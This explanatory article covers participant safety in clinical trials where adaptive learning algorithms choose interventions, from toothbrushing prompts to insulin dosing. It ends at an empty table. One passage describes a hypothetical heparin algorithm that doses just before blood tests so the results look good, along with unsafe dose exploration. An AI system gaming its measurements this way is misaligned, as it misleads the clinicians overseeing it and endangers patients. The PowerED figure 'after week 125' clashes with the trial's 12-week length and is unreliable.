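# Participant safety when an adaptive algorithm chooses interventions that affect body or behaviour

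## What does it mean for an algorithm to choose interventions in a trial?

In most clinical trials, a written protocol or a clinician determines what each participant receives. In some, the choice is made by an adaptive algorithm, a computer program that selects interventions using incoming data from participants' phones, wearable devices or implants. It often does so several times a day, usually without anyone approving the individual choices. Trials have used adaptive algorithms to time messages about exercise, weight loss, medication, chronic pain and smoking. The methods extend to treatments that act directly on the body. *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* (2026), a survey of the statistical problems in this field, describes such systems as automating "behavioral and/or biological treatment". The same kind of program can choose messages or drug doses, but a badly chosen dose does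 very different harm from a badly chosen message.

### The Oralytics trial

Oralytics, a toothbrushing programme for people at risk of dental disease, is a good first example because its designers have published nearly every detail of how the algorithm worked. The trial ran from September 2023 to July 2024 with patients from dental clinics at the University of California, Los Angeles. Each participant received a phone app and an electric toothbrush with sensors. Twice a day for 70 days, the algorithm chose whether the app would send a prompt, such as feedback on brushing or a motivational message. It made each choice about an hour before the participant's usual morning or evening brushing time.

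Each of these moments is a decision point, and every participant had 140. The option set consists of the interventions the algorithm can choose from at a decision point, including doing nothing. In Oralytics, the two options were to send a prompt or not.

Published counts of the participants differ. *Oralytics Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Trella, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives the planned number as about 70. Both *A Deployed Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm In An Oral Health Clinical Trial* (Trella, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) and *Effective monitoring of online AI decision-making algorithms in just-in-time adaptive interventions* (Trella, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) report that 79 people enrolled. The 2024 deployment paper analyses only 72 of them, because a software fault spoiled the data of seven. A later reanalysis, *Learning When to Intervene on Habitual Behaviors* (Gullapalli,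 Shetty and colleagues, 2026), uses 69, after leaving out ten people whose devices had synchronisation problems. A copy of the registry entry, *Micro-Randomized Trial to Optimize Digital Oral Health Behavior Change Interventions (DCBI)* (ClinicalTrials.Veeva), lists 98 without explaining the number. For questions of safety, the right count is 79, because it includes everyone who was subject to the algorithm's choices.

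The algorithm used only four facts about each person: whether it was morning or evening, how well they had brushed over the past week, how many prompts had been sent that week, and whether they had opened the app the day before. The toothbrush supplied the data for measuring success, a brushing score that Trella and colleagues define in the design paper as the seconds spent brushing minus the seconds spent pressing too hard. They capped the score at 180 so that the algorithm would not be rewarded for encouraging people to over-brush.

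### Policy, reward and exploration

A policy is the rule that uses what is known about a participant to choose an option or assign each option a probability. The Oralytics policy assigned probabilities. For example, it might give a 70% chance of a prompt to a participant who had brushed badly all week, and a random draw would then determine whether the prompt was sent.

The algorithm chooses interventions to maximize a number called the reward, which designers mean to stand for the participant's benefit. In Oralytics, the reward was the brushing score with a deduction for the burden of frequent prompts. The reward need not be a health measure. Trella and colleagues describe how MiWaves, a trial of an app to help young adults cut down on cannabis, rewarded its algorithm for participants' engagement with the app and its messages. The algorithm had no means of determining whether more engagement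 also meant less cannabis use.

Reinforcement learning methods learn a policy from the rewards that follow their choices. Unlike a fixed protocol, an algorithm that always chose the option that looked best so far could abandon a good option after an unlucky start and never collect the data that would correct the mistake. To avoid this, the algorithm sometimes chooses an option that doesn't currently look best so that it can learn more about it, which is called exploration. As a result, some participants sometimes receive the option that current evidence suggests is worse.

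Oralytics used a version of Thompson sampling, one of the oldest ways of handling this. The more likely an option is to be best, the more often the algorithm chooses it. Let *A*(*s*) be the expected reward from sending a prompt in situation *s*, minus the expected reward from not sending one. Thompson sampling in its basic form sends the prompt with probability

P( *A*(*s*) > 0, given the data so far ).

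If the data make it 80% likely that a prompt would help, the algorithm sends one 80% of the time. When there is little data, the probability stays near one half and the algorithm explores a lot. It explores less as evidence builds up. The Oralytics team smoothed this formula and kept the probabilities within bounds.

An algorithm learns online if it changes its own decision rule during the trial. Every Sunday, the Oralytics algorithm re-estimated its model using data from all participants to date, and the new policy applied to everybody for the following week. It started with the team's best guess, based on pilot data from nine people. It used that guess for every choice until the first Sunday after the fifteenth participant had started, which the designers expected to take about six weeks. The earliest participants therefore contributed data to a policy that could mainly benefit later ones.

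Although people differ, the trial used one policy for everyone because a single participant yields only 140 noisy data points, too few to learn much from. Trella and colleagues tested this decision afterwards by re-running the trial 500 times in simulation. The average brushing score was 69.7 seconds with the shared policy and 69.4 with separate policies for each participant. The gain is tiny, and a personal policy could in principle serve an unusual participant better, given enough time to learn.

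The same team checked whether the algorithm had learned real effects by simulating trials in which prompts made no difference in a given situation and comparing the results with those of the real trial. The algorithm had correctly learned that a prompt helped in the evening for people who had brushed poorly, received few prompts and not opened the app the day before. It had also learned that a prompt was ineffective in the morning for people who already brushed well, had received more prompts and had opened the app. But for poor brushers who had received more prompts and had not opened the app, the apparent benefit of a morning prompt was probably due to chance. A learning algorithm acts on such chance patterns too, because it cannot reliably distinguish them from real effects during the trial.

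### Just-in-time interventions and repeated randomisation

Oralytics is a just-in-time adaptive intervention, a type of intervention that delivers support by phone or wearable device when data suggest that the person needs it and can use it. *Just-in-Time Adaptive Interventions (JITAIs) in Mobile Health* describes the aim as providing the right type and amount of support at the right time. Doing nothing is often the right choice. *The Micro-Randomized Trial for Developing Digital Interventions* (Qian, Walton and colleagues, 2021) points out that frequent notifications irritate people and that people stop noticing them (habituation), so good practice is to send no more than are needed.

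Researchers often run a micro-randomised trial to find out when a prompt works. This kind of trial randomises each participant again at every decision point, whereas an ordinary randomised trial assigns each participant to treatment or control only once. *Designing m-Health interventions for precision mental health support* gives the example of a daily medication reminder, for which each person is randomised more than 100 times in four months. Researchers can then compare moments with and without the intervention, which can show that a prompt helps at one time of day and is useless at another.

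Micro-randomisation does not require a learning algorithm. In the standard design, the investigators set the randomisation probabilities beforehand and keep them fixed. Oralytics was a micro-randomised trial in which a learning algorithm updated the probabilities as results came in.

Qian and colleagues also give a simple example of a safety restriction. HeartSteps, a programme to get sedentary adults moving, sent suggestions to walk or stand up. A notification could distract a driver, so a trial of this kind can rule out prompts while a participant is driving and leave "do nothing" as the only option. A hard limit is a bound on the algorithm's choices that no learned policy can override. Trials usually pair it with a fallback, a procedure fixed in advance that takes over when the algorithm or its data fail.

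### Fixed rules, learning policies and advice to clinicians

People use the word "adaptive" for several arrangements that carry different risks.

Many adaptive interventions follow a fixed rule that responds to data. *Reinforcement Learning in Modern Biostatistics* (Deliu, Williams and Chakraborty, 2022) gives an example from weight loss. A patient with a body mass index above 30 gets an app plus coaching, and anyone else gets the app alone. After two weeks, those who have lost more than half a pound a week continue as before, and the rest also get text messages. The rule itself stays the same for the whole study, and an ethics committee can read all of it before anyone enrols.

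When a policy learns during the trial, the committee can review only the learning procedure beforehand, because the policy that a participant meets in week 20 depends on what happened to other people in weeks 1 to 19. *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* notes that the learning method and its settings often must be specified in advance, because changing them midway can invalidate the results. This can make the trial less safe, since a team that notices its algorithm learning something odd has a scientific reason not to intervene. A middle course is to learn a policy from an earlier study's data and keep it fixed during the trial.

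In a third arrangement, the program only advises a clinician, who may accept or reject its suggestion. How much this protects the patient depends on whether the clinician has the time and information to disagree. At the other extreme, a closed-loop system measures the body, chooses an intervention and delivers it without a person approving each step.

Whether an algorithm learns is separate from whether it acts without human approval. An insulin pump that doses by a formula set at the factory acts without approval but doesn't learn, while a program that updates itself every night may only print a recommendation. Much of the danger in automated treatment comes from the lack of an approval step, and would remain if the algorithm stopped learning.

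### How strong is the intervention?

A biobehaviourally significant intervention is strong enough to change a participant's physiology or behaviour in a way that matters to health. Insulin easily meets this definition, but a single toothbrushing reminder does not. An intervention is stronger when its effect is larger, faster or harder to reverse, or when the margin between a helpful and a harmful amount is narrower.

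| Intervention | What a wrong choice can do | Speed | Reversal | Margin for error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toothbrushing reminder | Annoy the participant, or miss a chance to help | Minutes | Easy, unless the participant gives up on the app | Wide |
| Exercise goal | Cause strain, a fall or discouragement | Hours to days | Usually full, though injuries take time | Wide for healthy people, narrower with heart disease |
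| Counselling for opioid misuse | Leave someone with too little support before a relapse or overdose | Days to weeks | More support can follow, but an overdose can kill | Hard to know in advance |
| Insulin dose | Push blood sugar dangerously low, or leave it too high | Minutes to hours | Sugar corrects a mild low if someone notices in time | Narrow, and different from meal to meal |
| Brain stimulation | Disturb movement or mood, or set off a seizure | Often seconds to minutes | Many effects fade when the current stops; damage from surgery may not | Often narrow, depending on the site and the device |

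The order is approximate. A large insulin overdose is more dangerous than many forms of brain stimulation, and an intervention's strength also depends on the person. Suggesting a brisk walk is a mild intervention for a healthy adult but a serious one for somebody with unstable heart disease. Counselling itself rarely injures anyone. The main danger is that the algorithm gives less of it to a person who needed more.

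Oralytics is at the low end of the scale, where a mistimed intervention does little harm. Participants gave their usual brushing times at the start, and the prompts followed those times throughout. Gullapalli and colleagues examined the 1,808 half-days that contained both a prompt and a brushing session, and found that in 47.6% of them the participant had brushed before the prompt came. Those prompts were too late to affect that session, and the result was an unnecessary notification. The team has since built a method that learns each person's brushing times, and is using it in a follow-up randomised trial. A mistimed insulin dose can put someone in hospital, and the toothbrushing figures can't be used to estimate how often an algorithm would make that mistake or what would follow.

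### Harm and adverse events

*Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines harm as an outcome strictly worse than the same person would have had under another action, and separates how often harm occurs from how much is lost when it does. Whether an outcome counts as harm therefore depends on which action it is compared with. If an algorithm withholds insulin from someone who needs it, that person is no worse off than under "do nothing", but is worse off than with the dose they should have had. When an algorithm chooses from a set of options, the natural comparison is with the other options in the set, so withholding is judged like any other choice. Even with mild prompts, an algorithm can err in either direction. *Monitoring Fidelity of Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Clinical Trials* (Trella, Nahum-Shani and colleagues, 2024) warns that too many prompts can lead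 to burden, habituation and dropout, and that too few take away the intended benefit.

An intervention can help people on average and still harm some of them. If a treatment raises the health score of 60 people in 100 by three points and lowers that of the other 40 by two, the average rises by one point. An algorithm that maximises average reward and cannot tell the two groups apart will learn to treat everybody. *Conformal Policy Learning with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees* (2026) uses a similar example, in which the choice that is best on average harms 40% of the group. If the treatment were a toothbrushing prompt, those people would brush for a few seconds less, but a drug might damage their health even as the average reward rose.

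Researchers cannot directly observe harm in this sense, because they cannot see what would have happened to the same person under the other option. Instead, they record adverse events, which are any unwanted medical or psychological occurrences during a trial, whatever their cause. An adverse event is serious if it involves death, danger to life, hospital care or lasting damage. Seriousness depends only on the outcome, so a participant in a toothbrushing study who goes to hospital after a car crash has had a serious adverse event. In many trials, an independent data and safety monitoring board reviews the results as they accumulate and can recommend stopping the trial.

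Adverse events and harm only partly overlap. A participant's car crash is an adverse event, but the algorithm probably had nothing to do with it. A participant who relapses after the algorithm withheld a counselling call may have been harmed by that choice, but the trial's records will show at most a relapse, and relapses are common among these participants. To link the relapse to the algorithm's choice, investigators need to know what the algorithm chose at each decision point and with what probability. They also need a comparison group or repeated randomisation to estimate what would have happened under the other option.

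## How does the risk of harm grow with the strength of the intervention?

An algorithm that chooses drug doses can hurt more people than one that chooses toothbrushing prompts, even if it makes no more mistakes. Hospitals already take special care with some drugs for this reason. The Institute for Safe Medication Practices' *High-Alert Medications in Acute Care Settings* (2024) lists drugs with a heightened risk of causing significant harm when used in error. Mistakes with these drugs may be no more common than with others, but the consequences are worse. Stronger interventions can also lead to more mistakes if the margin between a helpful and a harmful amount is narrow, because more of the available choices are then wrong.

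### A framework from 2019

In *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* (2019), Challen, Denny and colleagues drew on *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei and colleagues, 2016) and sorted eleven AI safety issues by how soon they expected medicine to face them. Most concerned programs that predict or advise, but the four longest-term issues concerned systems that keep learning and act on their own. The paper illustrated these four with heparin, a drug that prevents blood clots. Too much causes bleeding and too little allows clots, so staff adjust the dose using a blood test of clotting time.

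Challen and colleagues imagined an algorithm in control of a patient's heparin infusion. It might keep clotting time in range by following a schedule that delays the patient's other medicines (a negative side effect). It might give a pulse of heparin just before each blood test, so that the results look good while clotting stays uncontrolled between tests (reward hacking). It might try dangerously large doses to see whether they work faster (unsafe exploration). Or it might require more blood tests than staff can reasonably provide (unscalable oversight).

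In 2019 the paper called these problems "merely theoretical" in medicine. Insulin pumps that adjust their own dosing are now ordinary commercial products, and regulators have recorded injuries linked to faults in them.

Trella and colleagues argued in 2024 that existing frameworks, including that of Challen and colleagues, miss problems specific to algorithms that learn online. For example, a team can check a fixed model before using it, but can fully validate an online algorithm only after the trial has ended. The criticism is slightly unfair to Challen and colleagues, whose heparin algorithm does learn continuously, but they gave no guidance on running one in a trial. Zhao (2026), in *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, adds that a policy should require more evidence the more immediate and irreversible its actions are. Zhao also warns that limiting average harm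 may not be enough when a rare violation is severe.

### Exploration

While exploring, Oralytics sometimes sent a needless morning prompt to somebody who already brushed well, or skipped a prompt that would have helped. With heparin, the same kind of experiment could cause a haemorrhage or a clot.

Thompson sampling explores most where there is little data. In drug dosing, there is often little data on an option because clinicians have had good reason to avoid it, so the uncertainty that makes the option worth exploring can also be a sign of danger. Zhao makes the related point that policies learned from hospital records may recommend rare actions where the records offer the least support.

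Researchers usually train the algorithm on past records instead of letting it experiment on patients. This removes one risk but leaves little evidence about how the resulting policies affect people. *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning* (Frost, Vaidya and Harris, 2026) reviewed 50 healthcare studies of this kind and found that only three had tested their models in a prospective human trial.

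### Rewards that leave something out

An algorithm learns to avoid a harm only if its reward counts that harm. The Oralytics reward included two deductions for frequent prompts. One applied when a prompt went to someone who was already brushing well and had received many recently, and the other applied when the number of recent prompts passed a set threshold. If the designers had set these deductions badly, participants would have received some annoying messages.

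As an example of a strong intervention, Challen and colleagues describe an automated ventilator that keeps a patient's oxygen level up in the short term in a way that damages the lungs in the long term. Every reading the algorithm uses looks good while the injury develops. Rewarding an algorithm for short hospital stays has a similar flaw. Zhao and *Beyond Prediction* (2025), a survey of reinforcement learning in healthcare, both warn that it can encourage discharging patients too early.

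Adding a large penalty for the worst outcomes does not fully prevent the algorithm from choosing dangerous interventions. Suppose a designer deducts 1,000 points for a fatal overdose. A dose with a 1-in-10,000 chance of killing the patient then lowers the expected score by only 0.1 points, and the algorithm will choose it whenever the expected benefit is greater than that. A hard limit removes the dose from the available options. Zhao concludes that strict clinical exclusions shouldn't exist only as large negative rewards, because optimisation can override them in exchange for other rewards.

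### Delayed effects

A toothbrushing prompt may work tonight and still contribute to the participant deleting the app next week. By then the algorithm has sent several more prompts, and the data don't show which one was responsible. The Oralytics cost terms were a rough substitute for this information, immediately reducing the algorithm's reward to account for an effect that the designers expected later.

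Delay is more dangerous with drugs because harm can build up over several doses that each seem safe. *Reviewing the role of healthy volunteer studies in drug development* (Karakunnel, Bui and colleagues, 2018) describes a 2016 drug trial in Rennes, France. Single doses of up to 100 mg had raised no safety concerns. Volunteers then took 50 mg a day for five days, after which severe neurological side effects occurred and one volunteer died. No algorithm chose the doses, but an algorithm that judged each dose by its effects over the next few hours could easily have rated them all as safe.

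The way researchers prepare data can also confuse cause and effect. Hospital staff measure blood sugar and change insulin at irregular times, and researchers often group these events into equal blocks of time before training an algorithm. Frost and colleagues found that 43 of their 50 studies used data grouped this way. Suppose a nurse measures high blood sugar at 2:10 and raises the insulin in response at 2:40, within the same block. A common method pairs the 2:40 decision with measurements from the previous block and treats the 2:10 reading as if it came after the decision. In real intensive-care records, this reversal affected more than 70% of the cases in which a measurement and the insulin change that followed it fell in the same block.

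Frost and colleagues then tested the consequences on 30 virtual patients in a diabetes simulator. They trained three algorithms on the original data and on versions regularised into fixed time blocks. With four-hour blocks, all three did worse than the simulated clinician whose decisions they had learned from, and up to 60% worse than the same algorithms trained on the original timings. The usual check, which uses past data, predicted results 1.5 to 3 times better than the algorithms achieved. The simulator was simpler than a real hospital and its decision times were random, so the size of the effect in patients is unknown. But a policy could pass the standard check and enter a human trial despite being worse than existing care.

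### Faulty or missing sensor data

Wearable devices run out of battery and lose their connections, and people take them off. Švihrová, Dei Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Designing digital health interventions with causal inference and multi-armed bandits*, warn that any decision based on incomplete data may be biased. If a participant leaves a fitness tracker on its charger during a long walk, the algorithm may record an inactive afternoon and send a suggestion to walk, which the participant will probably ignore.

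False blood sugar readings can kill. *Glucose Monitor Sensor Recall*, a notice from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), describes sensors that gave readings below the true level. Someone who trusts such a reading may skip insulin or eat too much carbohydrate. By January 7, 2026, the manufacturer had reported 860 serious injuries and seven deaths associated with the problem. The FDA describes harm from people's own treatment decisions, but a closed-loop system can act on the same false reading before anyone compares it with how the patient feels.

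Missing data can be as dangerous as false data. The FDA's *Class 1 Device Recall t:slim X2 Insulin Pump with Interoperable Technology* (2025) describes pump software that misjudged the trend in blood sugar when it lost the sensor connection while readings were high. The pump could then give too much or too little insulin.

When an algorithm learns online, a false reading leads to a bad choice for one participant. If the reading also enters the data for the next update, it can distort the policy for everybody else.

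### Participants unlike those the algorithm learned from

A shared policy like the one in Oralytics may send badly timed prompts to a night-shift worker. People also change during a trial, for example when they fall ill, and Švihrová and colleagues describe algorithms that use only recent data to keep up. A short window of data lets the algorithm react quickly but makes it more sensitive to chance variation, while a long window can hide a real change.

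A stronger intervention can put participants into conditions that the algorithm has rarely encountered. If a new policy doses insulin more aggressively than the clinicians whose records it was learned from, it will cause low blood sugar more often than they did, and the algorithm will have few past examples of how to manage it. Frost and colleagues suggest that one error in an unfamiliar condition makes further errors likely, until performance collapses.

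*Beyond Body Weight*, a review of methods for predicting human doses, describes an extreme case of misleading prior evidence, a 1993 trial of the antiviral drug fialuridine. Tests in several animal species had shown no sign of the severe toxicity that followed in people. Five participants died and two needed liver transplants.

### One faulty update for everyone

If a Sunday update in Oralytics had gone wrong, every participant could have received useless prompts for a week, across 14 decision points. A week-long error in a drug trial could put every participant in hospital.

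A single software release can spread a fault widely. The FDA's *Tandem Diabetes Care, Inc. Recalls Version 2.7 of the Apple iOS t:connect* describes a phone app for insulin pumps that crashed and restarted repeatedly, which drained the pump's battery and could shut the pump down. The recall covered 85,863 devices in the United States, with 224 injuries and no deaths reported by April 15, 2024. The fault was in the app, not in the program that calculates doses, so any software a treatment depends on can cause this kind of harm, even if it never chooses an intervention.

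### Too little intervention

With mild interventions, doing nothing is usually the safe choice. A participant who misses a toothbrushing prompt is about as well off as someone without the app. For a person who depends on insulin, doing nothing can be the most dangerous option, because a lack of insulin can lead to diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening build-up of acids in the blood.

Several recent insulin pump faults were of this kind. Newsroom America's *FDA* (2026) reports that some Tandem Mobi pumps falsely detected blockages and, as a precaution, suspended insulin until the user responded to the alarm. By October 28, 2026, the manufacturer had reported 1,248 serious injuries and no deaths. The FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall iLet ACE Pump* (2026) describes a fault in which delayed sensor readings could make a pump switch to dosing without glucose data. The pump then gave background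 insulin and the meal doses that users requested, but stopped correcting high or low blood sugar.

An adaptive algorithm can also learn to withhold help. Zhao describes a feedback loop in which giving a group fewer resources lowers its measured benefit, which then leads the algorithm to give it even less. In a counselling trial, people who get few calls might do badly for lack of support, and the algorithm could then treat them as poor candidates for calls.

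### An expected-harm calculation

A simple calculation separates the algorithm's effect from the intervention's. The trial below is about the size planned for Oralytics, but its other numbers are invented.

If 70 participants have 140 decision points each, the algorithm makes 9,800 choices. Suppose the designers require it to choose the intervention with a probability of at least 0.2 at every decision point, so that researchers have enough data to compare moments with and without the intervention. The trial must deliver the intervention at least 1,960 times on average, whatever the algorithm has learned.

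Now suppose that the intervention is wrong at 5% of moments, or 490 in all. Even if the algorithm recognises every one of them and lowers the probability to 0.2, it will deliver the intervention at about 98 of them. The expected number of injuries is

*N* × *T* × *w* × *p* × *h*,

where *N* is the number of participants, *T* the decision points for each, *w* the share of moments at which the intervention is wrong, *p* the probability of delivering it at those moments, and *h* the chance that a wrong delivery causes an injury.

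| Chance of injury per wrong delivery | Expected injuries in the trial | Chance of at least one injury, if errors are independent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | about 0.01 | about 1% |
| 1 in 50 | about 2 | about 86% |

The two trials use the same algorithm, which makes the same number of mistakes in each. If the stronger intervention also has a narrower margin for error, so that it is wrong at 15% of moments, the expected number of injuries rises from about 2 to about 6.

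Withholding an intervention can do as much harm as delivering it. Suppose the designers also cap the probability of delivery at 0.8, and participants urgently need the intervention at a different 5% of moments. However well the algorithm has learned, it will withhold the intervention at about 98 of those moments. If one omission in 50 causes an injury, these omissions will cause about two more injuries on average.

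A trial of a strong intervention should not apply a floor like this when delivery would be dangerous. A trial of prompts may show how often the software makes certain mistakes, but it can't measure *h* for insulin.

### Shared errors

The average number of injuries is an incomplete measure of danger because it can be the same whether injuries occur separately or all at once. Suppose each wrong delivery in the stronger example has an independent 1-in-50 chance of causing an injury. Most trials would then have between zero and four injuries, and fewer than one in 10,000 would have ten or more. Now suppose instead that the only danger is a faulty update that has a 1-in-35 chance of occurring and would injure all 70 participants. The average is still two injuries per trial, but one trial in 35 would injure everyone and the rest would injure no one.

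Most real cases lie between these extremes. If each of *n* participants has the same probability *q* of injury, and the correlation between any two participants' injuries is *r*, the variance of the total is

*n* *q* (1 − *q*) [1 + (*n* − 1) *r*].

With 70 participants and two expected injuries, the standard deviation of the number of injuries is 1.4 if injuries are independent. A correlation of 0.1 between participants' injuries raises it to 3.9, and a perfect correlation raises it to 11.7. A weak correlation matters more in larger trials because it applies to more pairs of participants.

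Shared errors also weaken monitoring. The first injury can serve as a warning that protects the remaining participants, but not if a fault reaches everyone at once. Karakunnel and colleagues describe a 2006 London trial of TGN1412, a drug that stimulates the immune system, in which investigators dosed six volunteers simultaneously. All six rapidly became severely ill and needed intensive care, though none died. No algorithm was involved there either. *Beyond Body Weight* says the disaster encouraged sentinel dosing, in which one volunteer receives a new drug before the others. A team running an adaptive algorithm could similarly give each update to a few participants first.

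Sharing one algorithm across participants also has an advantage. Hedden and Raghavan (2026) argue in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* that, in hiring, problems may be easier to detect when one algorithm makes all the decisions. In a trial, one correction can also fix the problem for everyone. But that helps only if the team finds the fault before it does serious damage, and a strong intervention leaves less time to find it. Separate policies for each participant would not remove the risk either, because they would usually run on the same code.

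### What adaptivity adds

Many of these dangers exist without learning, and none of the recall notices above lists online learning as a cause. The notices are evidence of risks that an adaptive trial of insulin would also have. A wrong dose is equally likely to cause injury whether a person or an algorithm chose it.

An adaptive algorithm tries out interventions to learn their effects, and its policy can change after the ethics committee has reviewed the trial. If it learns from pooled data, one participant's bad data can affect another's treatment. Learning from the results of its own choices can also make its mistakes look justified.

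An adaptive algorithm can also reduce risk. In the invented trial, a fixed probability of 0.5 would produce 245 deliveries at the 490 wrong moments, and about 4.9 injuries at the higher injury rate. An adaptive algorithm that learned well would approach 98 deliveries and two injuries. One that wrongly raised the probability to its maximum of 0.8 would approach 392 deliveries and almost eight injuries. If all participants share one policy, they are all exposed to the same mistake.

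## What harm have trials of messages, coaching and counselling recorded?

None of the main trials of adaptive messages and counselling reports an injury caused by an algorithm's choices. But most of them published no count of adverse events, so they are weak evidence of safety.

Trials of messages, coaching and counselling usually measured whether people tolerated the intervention, by looking for burden, habituation or dropout, which includes participants who stay enrolled but stop supplying data. These are not direct measures of clinical worsening, which is a decline in health such as deeper depression or a relapse into opioid misuse. A dropout count does not show whether a participant who stopped answering was annoyed, bored, recovered or seriously ill.

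### Exercise prompts

The largest trial is PEARL, which Google ran with users of Fitbit activity trackers in the United States. Lee, Hegde and colleagues (2025) describe it in *A Personalized Exercise Assistant using Reinforcement Learning (PEARL)*. The team randomised 13,463 adults to four arms for 60 days. All had said they walked fewer than 8,000 steps a day. One arm got no messages. The other three got one message a day, chosen at random in one arm, by a fixed rule based on a survey in another, and by a reinforcement learning algorithm in the third. The algorithm had 12 options, each combining one of six themes with one of two delivery times, and it could not choose to send nothing. To explore, it picked an option at random 20% or 30% of the time.

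After a month, the algorithm's group had gained 296 more steps a day than the group without messages, 218 more than the random group and 238 more than the fixed-rule group. In the second month, its lead over the group without messages fell to 210 steps, and its leads over the other two groups were no longer statistically significant. Habituation could explain the smaller effect, although a model of the daily data showed no significant decline in the effect.

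Lee and colleagues give no count of adverse events, but they report that 1,522 people (11.3%) withdrew. Withdrawal was most common in the group that got no messages (13.5%), the opposite of what one would expect if the messages had been a heavy burden. Participants could also rate each message, and they gave the lowest ratings to those about their physical surroundings, some of which mentioned pavements or stairs that they did not have nearby. The exit survey is less useful because only 2,151 people answered it, and almost half of the respondents who had received no messages said they would recommend the messages.

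The algorithm's reward depended only on step counts, so a walk that injured someone's knee would at first have counted as a success. The analysis could also have missed the injury, because it included only people who had walked at least 500 steps on at least seven days of each month. Someone who broke an ankle and barely walked for four weeks could have been excluded. The final analysis covered 7,711 people, or 57% of those enrolled (the paper gives 68%), although some of the others were excluded because they had walked too much before the trial to be eligible. In the version accepted for publication in August 2026, Lee and colleagues add that "long-term retention remains a challenge".

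DIAMANTE was a smaller trial with more vulnerable participants. It recruited 195 people with diabetes and symptoms of depression and analysed data from 168 (Aguilera, Arévalo Avalos and colleagues, 2024, *Effectiveness of a Digital Health Intervention Leveraging Reinforcement Learning*). For 24 weeks, one group got only a weekly question about mood. Two others also got daily messages about walking, chosen at random for one group and by a Thompson sampling algorithm for the other. By the end, daily steps had risen by an estimated 606 in the algorithm's group, 136 in the mood-question group and 59 in the random group. But the algorithm's group had started lowest, averaging 2,277 steps on the first day against about 3,500 and 3,700 in the others, so some of its gain may have been a return to normal.

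The DIAMANTE algorithm could choose not to send a motivational message, but it did so only 9% of the time, compared with 24% under random choice. One feedback message told people they had not reached their goal the day before, which could discourage somebody who is already depressed. Aguilera and colleagues report depression scores from the start of the trial but none from the end. They also don't report answers to the weekly mood question or the number of falls or episodes of low blood sugar, both of which exercise can cause in people with diabetes.

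### Mood messages

StayWell, a 60-day texting trial, measured participants' depression before and after. Arévalo Avalos, Rosales and colleagues (2025), in *Personalizing a mental health texting intervention using reinforcement learning*, analysed data from 1,121 adults in the trial. Everyone got a daily text asking them to rate their mood. Two of the three groups also got tips based on cognitive and dialectical behaviour therapy, chosen at random for one group and by an algorithm designed to maximise the mood ratings for the other.

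Depression scores fell by 27% in the group whose tips were chosen by the StayWell algorithm, 23% in the group given random tips and 24% in the group without tips, and the differences were not statistically significant. A later analysis found that the algorithm did better than random choice for people with mild symptoms, but the team had not planned that comparison. The algorithm learned separately for each person, which may have left it with too little data.

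The tips seem to have been a slight burden. People who got no tips answered 81% of the mood questions, compared with 74% in the algorithm's group. After answering, participants could get a message commenting on their rating. Those who got one every time answered 76% of the questions, and those who got one a third of the time answered 80%.

The team programmed the system to flag words that could signal danger, such as "kill", "die" and "hurt", and staff reviewed each alert within 24 hours. The trial produced 20 alerts, of which 19 were false. The system had found "kill" in "skills" and "die" in "San Diego". The other alert came from a participant who had written about dying to end their misery. The lead researcher checked on the participant by text, and they confirmed that they were safe and went on to finish the trial.

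One real alert is surprisingly few among more than a thousand people, many of them depressed. The system could only detect suicidal thoughts that people put in a text message, so it would have missed anyone who became suicidal and stopped replying. The depression questionnaire, the PHQ-8, would have missed them too, because it omits the question about suicidal thoughts in the standard nine-item version.

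Arévalo Avalos and colleagues report average scores, which can hide deterioration in individuals, and don't say how many people got worse. In the algorithm's group, depression scores fell by an average of 3.1 points, with a standard deviation of 4.7. If the changes followed a bell curve, roughly a quarter of the participants in that group ended with a higher score than they started with. Much of that worsening would be ordinary fluctuation, and the figure is similar in the other two groups, so it isn't evidence against the algorithm.

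The analysis also left out two groups who matter for safety: 54 people who had quit by texting "STOP", on average after 17 days, and 97 people in the algorithm's arm who did not get the intended messages because of a coding error.

### Rationed counselling

In the trials above, the worst choice an algorithm was likely to make was a badly judged message. In PowerED, an algorithm decided how much counselling to give people at risk from opioids. *An Automatically Adaptive Digital Health Intervention to Decrease Opioid-Related Risk* (Piette, Thomas and colleagues, 2023) describes the study of 228 patients who had gone to an emergency department in pain and reported recent opioid misuse. Every week for 12 weeks, the algorithm gave each patient a short recorded call, a longer recorded call or a 20-minute live call with a counsellor. Its reward was based on patients' reports of how they used opioids.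 When a live call and a recorded one looked equally good, it chose the recorded one to save counsellors' time.

Live calls made up 33.5% of sessions in the first five weeks of the trial and 16.4% after week 125. Patients' self-reported risk fell over the same period, most clearly among those who started with the highest risk. Piette and colleagues conclude that the algorithm learned to direct counselling to where it helped.

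The evidence for that conclusion is weaker than it looks. Veeva's *Reducing Non-Medical Opioid Use*, a copy of the trial's registration, describes a plan to enrol 600 people and give half of them enhanced usual care, but the 2023 paper analyses only the group whose treatment the algorithm chose. Later patients may have reported less risk for reasons unrelated to the algorithm, such as the pandemic. The reward also gave the best possible score to patients who reported taking no opioid pills all week, so someone who had switched to heroin could have looked like a success.

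Missing answers are a bigger problem. The share of patients who answered at least one automated call about their opioid use fell from 89.5% in week 1 to 65.9% in week 12. When a patient didn't answer, the algorithm used the last week for which it had data. A patient who relapsed and stopped answering would therefore have kept the risk score from before the relapse, and the algorithm would have had no new reason to offer a live call. Piette and colleagues acknowledge that the system had no data on overdoses or emergency visits. Without such data, nobody can tell whether halving the share of live calls hurt anyone.

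Helping people cut down on opioids carries risks even without an algorithm. *Interventions to reduce opioid use for patients with chronic non-cancer pain*, a review, cites a trial in which 7% of people in the programme reported problems such as withdrawal symptoms, poor sleep or suicidal thoughts, compared with 3% of those in usual care.

An earlier trial by the same group is more reassuring, because it had a comparison arm. According to Piette and colleagues, 278 patients with chronic pain got either ten standard sessions of telephone therapy or a mix of long calls, short calls and recorded messages chosen by an algorithm. Those given the algorithm's mix did at least as well on pain-related disability, with less than half the therapist time. They also answered 88% of the monitoring calls, so the algorithm had much more data to work with. It is uncertain whether the result carries over to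 people who misuse opioids, because for them a missed warning can end in an overdose.

The four trials with learning algorithms measured quite different things:

| Trial | Burden and habituation | Dropout | Clinical worsening |
|---|---|---|---|
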